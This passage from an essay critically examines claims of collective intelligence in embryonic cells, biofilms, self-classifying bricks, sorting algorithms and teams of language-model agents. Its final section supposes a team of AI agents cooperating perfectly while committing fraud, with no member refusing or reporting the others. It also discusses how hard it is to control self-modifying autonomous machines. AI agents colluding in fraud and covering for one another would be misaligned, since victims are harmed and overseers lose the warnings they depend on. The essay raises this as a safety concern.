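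In zebrafish, the rhythm itself is not collective, but its speed and precision may be. Webb and colleagues measured a cycle of about 79 minutes in isolated cells and about 43 minutes in pieces of intact tailbud in culture. They also calculated a quality factor, roughly the number of cycles over which a rhythm stays predictable. Its median was 4.6 in the 54 steadiest isolated cells and 10 in tissue inside the embryo. Some of that gap could be due to culture conditions, since the tissue was in a living animal and the cells were in a dish. Isolation also doesn't always make a cell's rhythm imprecise, since the same calculation gave a median of 20 for the daily clocks of individual connective-tissue cells.

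Webb's and Rohde's results weaken one part of McMillen and Levin's case and support another. McMillen and Levin define collective intelligence as requiring competent parts, and a zebrafish cell that can time its own maturation is more competent than they recognized.

### Mouse cells and the average rhythm

The mouse fits McMillen and Levin's description better. Hubaud, Regev and colleagues (2017) reported in *Excitable Dynamics and Yap-Dependent Mechanical Cues Drive the Segmentation Clock* that isolated mouse cells flattened onto the dish and their segmentation clock stopped. According to Diaz‐Cuadros and Pourquie, the team then confined different numbers of cells to small patches and found that the cells oscillated only above a minimum density. When the team packed the separated cells together again, they resumed oscillating and quickly synchronized, even though they came from several embryos.

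However, the team could also restart an isolated cell by blocking Yap, a protein involved in cells' responses to mechanical conditions. An isolated mouse cell evidently has a working clock, and other cells help create the conditions in which it runs. The surface of the dish also matters. Rohde and colleagues note that isolated mouse cells have kept oscillating on a surface coated with albumin, and that human cells grown from stem cells oscillate alone when Yap is blocked. The evidence from chicks is weaker. An early experiment preserved separated cells at intervals instead of filming them, and according to the review *Timing by rhythms*, the researchers could not distinguish a noisy clock from random changes in gene activity.

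Mouse cells clearly synchronize when they are together. Tsiairis and Aulehla (2016), in *Self-Organization of Embryonic Genetic Oscillators into Spatiotemporal Wave Patterns*, separated the presomitic cells of several mouse embryos, mixed them at random and packed them together. Within five or six hours the cells had organized themselves into several centres, each sending out waves. When a drug blocked Notch, the individual cells kept oscillating about as strongly as before but never synchronized. This is the best evidence in the case for a collective contribution, because the cells were just as crowded and the drug had removed only a channel of communication.

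Tsiairis and Aulehla also found that fast cells slowed down and slow cells sped up until they shared a period close to the arithmetic mean of their starting periods. No pacemaker cells set the rhythm. In a further experiment, the team sorted cells by whether their clock signal was at its peak or its trough, then let each batch synchronize separately. The two batches ended up half a cycle apart, so the cells had kept their place in the cycle while they were separated.

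These findings suggest a simpler reading of the grafts, in which a transplanted cell has its own memory but adjusts to its neighbors because they outnumber it. If one cell in ten had a period of 180 minutes and the rest had periods of 120, the mean would be 126 minutes. To reach it, the odd cell would shift by 54 minutes and each of the others by only 6. Being in a group is an advantage because such averaging can make a tissue's rhythm steadier than any one cell's, but it does not require the cells to search for anything.

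### Fragments, bacteria and frog embryos

McMillen and Levin also compare a whole cell with its pieces. In an electric field, skin cells called keratocytes crawl toward the negative electrode, while fragments of keratocytes crawl toward the positive one. They describe the intact cell as a collective of such fragments. That is doubtful, because a cell does not form by fragments coming together, and the fragments may behave differently because cutting up the cell removed machinery that none of them can replace. The claim would be more convincing if experimenters fused several fragments and the product crawled toward the negative electrode. Sun and colleagues, who reported the difference in direction in 2013, refer in their title to "competing pathways", which is a mechanistic explanation.

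Bacteria are a fairer test because each one is a complete organism that can live alone. In a biofilm, a dense community attached to a surface, bacteria use electrical signals to coordinate their metabolism and growth over long distances. McMillen and Levin report that the resulting growth cycles benefit the community but do some harm to its individual members. The signals also attract new bacteria, including those of other species, and researchers have used light to make lasting changes to the bacteria's behaviour. This is good evidence that biofilms are collective. McMillen and Levin say less about whether they are intelligent, and describe no experiment in which a biofilm finds a new way to feed itself after researchers block its usual one.

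In *Embryos assist morphogenesis of others through calcium and ATP signaling mechanisms* (2024), Tung, Sperry and colleagues, including McMillen and Levin, compared *Xenopus* embryos raised alone with embryos raised in groups of different sizes. They exposed the embryos to a range of chemical and molecular-biological treatments that disrupt development, and kept the exposure per embryo constant so that embryos in larger groups did not each receive a smaller dose. Embryos alone or in small groups were much more sensitive to the treatments than those in large groups, and the survival rate rose with group size.

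The result is hard to explain by large groups clearing a chemical from the water, because the effect also appeared with molecular-biological treatments. As the title indicates, Tung's team attribute it to signalling between embryos that involves calcium and ATP, a molecule that cells use both as fuel and as a signal. The result is good evidence that being in a group helps an embryo reach a normal form under difficult conditions, but each embryo is still building its own body. Similarly, penguins stay warmer in a large huddle than in a small one, but the huddle has no body temperature of its own to maintain. The group of embryos would need a goal of its own to count as a collective intelligence in the full sense.

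### How much better is the group?

These comparisons use different yardsticks, such as memory, precision and survival. Chis-Ciure and Levin have proposed a common one, called search efficiency:

K = log10(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

K compares the time, energy or other resource an agent uses to reach a goal with what a blind searcher uses. The blind searcher moves at random through the same problem space, under the same physical constraints, and uses the same amount per step. A K of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient.

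McMillen and Levin's first example is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, crawling toward a chemical attractant about 100 micrometres away. They estimate that the trip would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds by random wandering and that the amoeba makes it in about 100. This makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times more efficient, with a K of about 2.2 to 2.3. A different standard formula for the random walk would halve the advantage. The 100-second estimate also looks too low, because they say that the amoeba extends a 3-micrometre protrusion about every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moved it forward by its full length, the trip would take about 500 seconds and the amoeba would be 30 to 40 times more efficient.

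The second example shows a much larger gain in efficiency. Flatworms placed in a barium solution usually lose their heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate barium. About 2,700 of the worm's gene transcripts differ in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing the right ten of them, which gives about 5.6 × 10^27 possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worms need about 3.2 million seconds, so they are roughly 10^21 times more efficient than that search, which gives a K of about 21.

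Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, but they undermine that claim by saying that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the assumed blind search. If tolerance depended on five genes instead of ten, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6, and the advantage would shrink by a factor of several trillion. They also assume that partial success doesn't help the blind search. A thief who has to guess a ten-digit combination all at once faces ten billion possibilities, but if the lock clicks at each correct digit, a hundred tries are enough. A worm that became slightly healthier with each useful change would be like the thief with the clicking lock, and would need far less intelligence than a K of 21 suggests.

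Even a reliable K would not show that an intelligence was collective. Here is a hypothetical case, with invented numbers:

| Searcher | Cost of reaching the goal | K |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 10,000 | 0 |
| One member | 100 | 2 |
| Group | 10 | 3 |

The claim of collective intelligence rests on the difference between the group's score of 3 and the single member's score of 2. If the member also scored 3, the group would be just as intelligent by this measure, but not because it was a group. The difference equals log10(100/10), because the blind-search term cancels out when the member and the group face the same problem. The comparison most important to McMillen and Levin's thesis therefore does not depend on the assumption that makes the flatworm figure so fragile.

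It has its own difficulties. If the costs in the table are energy per member and the group has twenty members, the group uses 200 in total and its K drops to 1.7, below that of a member working alone. If the costs are times, ten members searching independently might find the goal in a tenth of the time by luck, without exchanging any information. The proper control is a group of the same size whose members cannot communicate. Tsiairis and Aulehla approximated this by blocking Notch.

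Chis-Ciure and Levin compare the amoeba and the flatworm with blind search, but they do not compare the flatworm's tissue with one of its stem cells. Webb's team and Tung's team did compare groups with individuals, but they measured the precision of a rhythm and the health of embryos, respectively. To express either result as a difference in K, someone would first have to specify what the cells or embryos were searching for.

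## Robots and AI systems made of competent parts

The 2024 article contains little about machines. McMillen and Levin compare biological levels with the layers of an artificial neural network, in which the first layer receives the pixels of an image and each later layer extracts larger features. They expect research on robot swarms to enrich their field. Near the end, they write that engineers who build robot swarms and AI systems still "largely work with passive matter where competency exists only at one scale".

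A unit in an ordinary neural network adds up its inputs and passes on a number. It is not a competent part, because it has no local goal toward which it could correct errors. The closing remark is more interesting because it implies that engineers could build better machines from parts that solve problems themselves. Levin and others have developed that idea in later work.

### Design principles from living things

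The fuller case comes from Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They start from James's definition and add that organisms also take on entirely new kinds of problem. They draw five design principles from biology:

- Organisms are autonomous from the start, and set and maintain their own goals.
- Bodies and minds grow by assembling parts that are themselves active.
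- Organisms keep rebuilding themselves, and adapt by doing so.
- They exploit physical constraints, as a walking animal exploits gravity.
- Their parts signal to one another constantly, which lets goals of the whole guide the parts.

Growth from active parts is the principle closest to the 2024 remark. In most robots, one central program controls inert hardware. A body grows from cells that can already look after themselves, and evolution adds new abilities on top of old ones without removing them. Pezzulo and Levin compare the brain's defensive circuits, each of which keeps some independence, to the successive walls of a medieval castle. Modular robots come closest to this design, but people still manufacture the modules and decide what each one is for. Pezzulo and Levin aim for a machine that makes its own parts and changes their roles.

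Pezzulo and Levin illustrate signalling with an experiment in which a salamander's tail was grafted onto its flank. The tail slowly turned into a limb, and cells at its tip became fingers, although nothing near them was damaged. They infer that a goal of the whole body reached cells that had no information about it. The graft shows that distant tissue can redirect cells, but a signal spreading from the flank through the graft might explain the change without any stored plan of the body. The idea appeals to engineers because they could specify a goal for the whole and leave the parts to find a way of reaching it.

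Pezzulo and Levin declare that Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on bio-inspired AI, sponsors research in Levin's laboratory. Their funders also include the European Research Council, Italian and EU programmes and the John Templeton Foundation.

### Parts that defect

Parts with goals of their own may pursue them at the expense of the whole. Pezzulo and Levin interpret cancer as a case of this, in which a cell disconnects from the signals that bind it to the body and returns to the ancient single-cell goals of surviving, moving and reproducing. They think machines could one day suffer from "robot cancer". Machines avoid it for now because engineers correct errors in the parts and give them very little autonomy, so a faulty memory chip can spoil a calculation but doesn't compete with the processor for electricity.

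The tadpoles with melanoma-like pigment cells fit this picture less well, because their cells usually converted together. The parts of a machine made of competent parts could also fail together, all following a bad signal. Tighter control would help keep parts from breaking away, but it could make a shared failure worse.

### Bricks that classify their own shape

A team led by Sebastian Risi, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen and the company Sakana AI, has built a collective of this general kind in hardware. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (Moreno, Faina and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes cubes that each contain a small computer and have a connector on every face. People stack the cubes into an object such as a table or a guitar, and the cubes have to determine what kind of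 object they form without any cube receiving its position or a picture of the whole.

Each cube stores 28 numbers. One marks it as part of the object, 20 serve as memory, and seven score the possible answers: plane, chair, car, table, house, guitar or boat. Each cycle, a cube exchanges numbers with the cubes that touch it, then updates its own numbers with a small neural network. All the cubes run the same network.

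Information travels at most one cube per cycle, so McMillen and Levin's perceptual field has a definite size. The physical cubes took 23 cycles, about 70 seconds, to agree, and by then a cube's answer could depend on cubes up to 23 steps away. In a simulated chair, the cubes of the seat and the backrest first classified themselves as separate tables. A signal then spread from the backrest until all of them switched to "chair".

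Moreno and colleagues trained the network in simulation on 487 shapes, giving every cube the right label and adjusting the shared network to fit. Accuracy averaged 98.97%, ranging from 85% for houses to nearly 100% for chairs. They measured this on the training shapes, so it mainly shows that the network had learned its examples. They tried only four altered shapes. The cubes correctly classified a table with five short legs, a boat with its bridge off centre and a small plane, but mistook a small table for a chair.

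The physical tests used four objects, from a guitar of 26 cubes to a round table of 197. The cubes identified each object correctly in all three runs. The team then silenced 5%, 10% or 15% of the cubes at random. The cubes still identified the plane and the boat fairly reliably at 15%, but one failure in the guitar's neck could cut it in two and spoil the result. A cube treats a silent neighbour as an empty space, so silencing cubes closely resembles removing them. Hutson reports in *These smart bricks know what object they make up* that simulated cubes could often identify their object after the team had removed 15% of them.

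These results are strong evidence that the classification is collective. A single cube detects only what arrives at its six faces, and breaking communication through the guitar's neck disrupts the classification even though nearly every cube still works. This resembles the experiment in which blocking Notch stopped mouse cells from synchronizing.

The evidence for intelligence in James's sense is weaker. When the cubes reach the same answer by routing messages around silent ones, they reach a fixed end by varied means, but that end is only a label. Repair would be a better test. Moreno and colleagues trained simulated cells to indicate the direction of missing neighbours, then started from a small cluster and added cells wherever the existing ones indicated. With the largest network, the regrown shapes scored between 0.91 and 0.95 out of 1 for planes, boats, cars, tables and chairs, but only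 0.67 for guitars and 0.64 for houses.

This resembles a flatworm rebuilding itself from a fragment, except that the real cubes cannot move or fetch other cubes. In the 2025 experiments, the program also gave every cell a compressed description of the target shape, so the cells did not have to store the goal jointly.

The cubes are also barely competent parts. They have no needs or local goals, so they cannot defect. Their design also gives a reason to doubt that a larger collective automatically has a larger perceptual field. Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks* describes simulations with more than 18,000 cubes, in which the team had to give the cubes a more capable network to maintain performance as objects became larger and more complex.

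### Numbers that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for intelligence in sorting algorithms, which are simple procedures for putting a list of numbers in order. Usually one program compares and moves all the numbers, but Zhang and colleagues made each number follow its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In their selection sort, it can swap with a number far away. They then "froze" some numbers to represent damaged cells.

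All the decentralized versions ended with fewer errors than the conventional ones when some numbers were frozen. Zhang and colleagues also report that the lists sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered, which they call delayed gratification. Their measure of delayed gratification for decentralized bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. They interpret this as going around an obstacle, which James's magnet cannot do.

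That result would be remarkable, but it depends on how one measures order. Zhang and colleagues count the neighbouring pairs that are in the right order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 in the list 2, 4, 1, 3 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, and their count falls from two to one, so the list appears to have moved backwards. But if one counts all pairs, adjacent or not, the number in the wrong order falls from three to two. Each swap in decentralized bubble sort removes exactly one such pair, so by this measure the algorithm never moves backwards, with or without frozen numbers.

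Nor does bubble sort get around a number that cannot move at all. Since numbers swap only with their neighbours, none can cross it, and the stretches on either side sort themselves separately. It is possible to calculate how many errors this would leave in a list of 100 numbers if the frozen ones were in random places:

| Immovable numbers | Errors expected if each is a wall | Errors in bubble sort | Errors in selection sort |
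|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The errors that Zhang and colleagues report for bubble sort are almost exactly what would result if the frozen numbers were walls, with the other numbers stuck behind them like James's iron filings behind the card. Selection sort does better, leaving about one error for each frozen number, because its numbers can jump over the frozen ones. Although selection sort coped best with frozen numbers, its delayed gratification did not clearly increase as more numbers were frozen, and it was a different algorithm whose backtracking appeared to respond to the obstacles.

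Zhang and colleagues also mixed numbers that followed different rules. Numbers with the same rule tended to cluster together during sorting, although no rule depended on which rule a neighbour followed. On a scale where random mixing gives 0.5, clustering peaked at 0.72 when bubble sort and selection sort were mixed, compared with 0.65 in a control where both groups followed the same rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clusters form because numbers with a faster rule reach their places first and so end up side by side.

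In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, forum user vladiim relays an objection from Brett Hall on the podcast TokCast. The objection is that once each number acts on its own, one is studying a system of interacting agents rather than the original algorithm, and researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair criticism of the clustering result, but it does not affect the finding that the decentralized versions tolerate damage better.

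The case in the study most like defection was one in which some numbers sorted upward and others downward. Although every number followed its own rule correctly, none of these lists became fully sorted. They reached a standoff with between 38% and 74% of the numbers in ascending order, depending on the rules involved.

### Teams of language-model agents

McMillen and Levin's remark about passive parts is harder to apply to a team of language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans, uses tools and checks the results. A good agent can complete a task alone, so it is far more competent than a brick. But the agent runs on passive chips, and its goal usually comes from a person or another agent. Such a team is competent at two scales, the agent and the team, whereas an animal is competent at many.

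McMillen and Levin do not discuss these teams, but their two tests also apply. To test a team's intelligence, one could present it with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing member. To test whether that intelligence is collective, one would compare the team with its members working alone.

*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025), which draws on research on animals, argues that groups outperform individuals because they have more senses, memory, processing capacity and possible actions. However, groups also use resources to communicate and combine their work, and their members may have conflicting aims. The paper distinguishes a group that does the same thing as an individual with more resources from one that solves the problem in a new way. If ten agents beat one agent while using ten times as much computing, the extra computing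 may fully explain the difference.

Averaging is the simplest way for a group to improve on its members. If *n* members make independent errors with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, so ten members reduce it by 90%. If any two members' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is

σ² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of ten members reduces the error variance by only 45%, and no number of members could reduce it by more than half. Ten copies of one language model are likely to share many mistakes. A single agent could also make ten attempts and average them.

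A fair comparison therefore gives a team and a single agent the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues gave single agents and several kinds of team the same tools and the same limit on how much text they could process. On a financial reasoning task that divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

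By McMillen and Levin's standard, the financial team has a good claim to be a collective intelligence, but the planning team does not, even though its agents were just as competent. The agents used models from 2025. Stronger models could make teams more useful by coordinating better, or less useful by doing more alone.

### Who decides what matters?

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues deny that any of these systems could be intelligent in the way organisms are. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), they argue that an organism lives in a world where it could attend to an unlimited number of things. Before it can solve a problem, it must pick out what is relevant, and it does so because it has to keep itself alive. An algorithm starts with a problem that someone has already defined. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can fully capture the step from an undefined situation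 to a defined problem.

The bricks and the sorting lists are good examples of McMillen and Levin's point. Risi's team chose the seven possible answers, and Zhang's team decided that numbers should go in order. A brick cannot detect when an event such as a fire has made its shape irrelevant.

Levin takes a more permissive view. Pezzulo and Levin say that algorithms can be intelligent, and that even sorting algorithms might qualify, though a simple loop through a list might not. They want experiments to settle each case. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, treats cognition as a matter of degree. The paper also describes the opposing view, that cognition begins only when a system has certain features, and acknowledges its proponents' worry that a loose definition makes the word trivial. It answers them with the same test of usefulness that McMillen and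 Levin apply to cells.

Pezzulo and Levin, who make autonomy the first of their principles, agree with Jaeger and colleagues that current AI systems generally receive their goals, data and possible actions from outside. But Pezzulo and Levin treat autonomy as a matter of degree that better design can increase, while Jaeger and colleagues think that computation alone will never provide it.

James's definition doesn't resolve this, because it takes the goal as given and covers only how flexibly a system pursues it. A system could therefore meet his definition and still fail Jaeger's test. Language-model agents complicate the dispute because they can turn a vague request into a list of specific tasks. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that such an agent's sense of what matters comes from the people who wrote its training text, and that nothing is at stake for the agent itself.

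### Two kinds of alignment

McMillen and Levin use "alignment" to describe how the cells of an early embryo cooperate to build one body. In AI safety, the word usually means that an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. Cells or agents can be aligned with one another without the whole being aligned with anyone's wishes. For example, a team of AI agents could share information perfectly and work together without conflict while committing fraud.

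The biology offers no reason to expect that alignment among a system's parts will align the whole system with human goals. Cells that build a two-headed flatworm cooperate as closely as cells that build a normal one. In a machine, close cooperation could even remove a safeguard, because a member that defects from the team, by refusing to go along or by reporting the others, may be the only warning people get.

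Some of Pezzulo and Levin's principles would make machines harder to align with human aims. They recommend machines that generate and sustain their own goals, and they acknowledge that greater autonomy raises ethical questions. They also point out that it is unclear how anyone could reliably evaluate or control a machine that keeps changing both its program and its hardware. Their proposals for binding parts together address a different problem, how to keep such a machine from falling apart.
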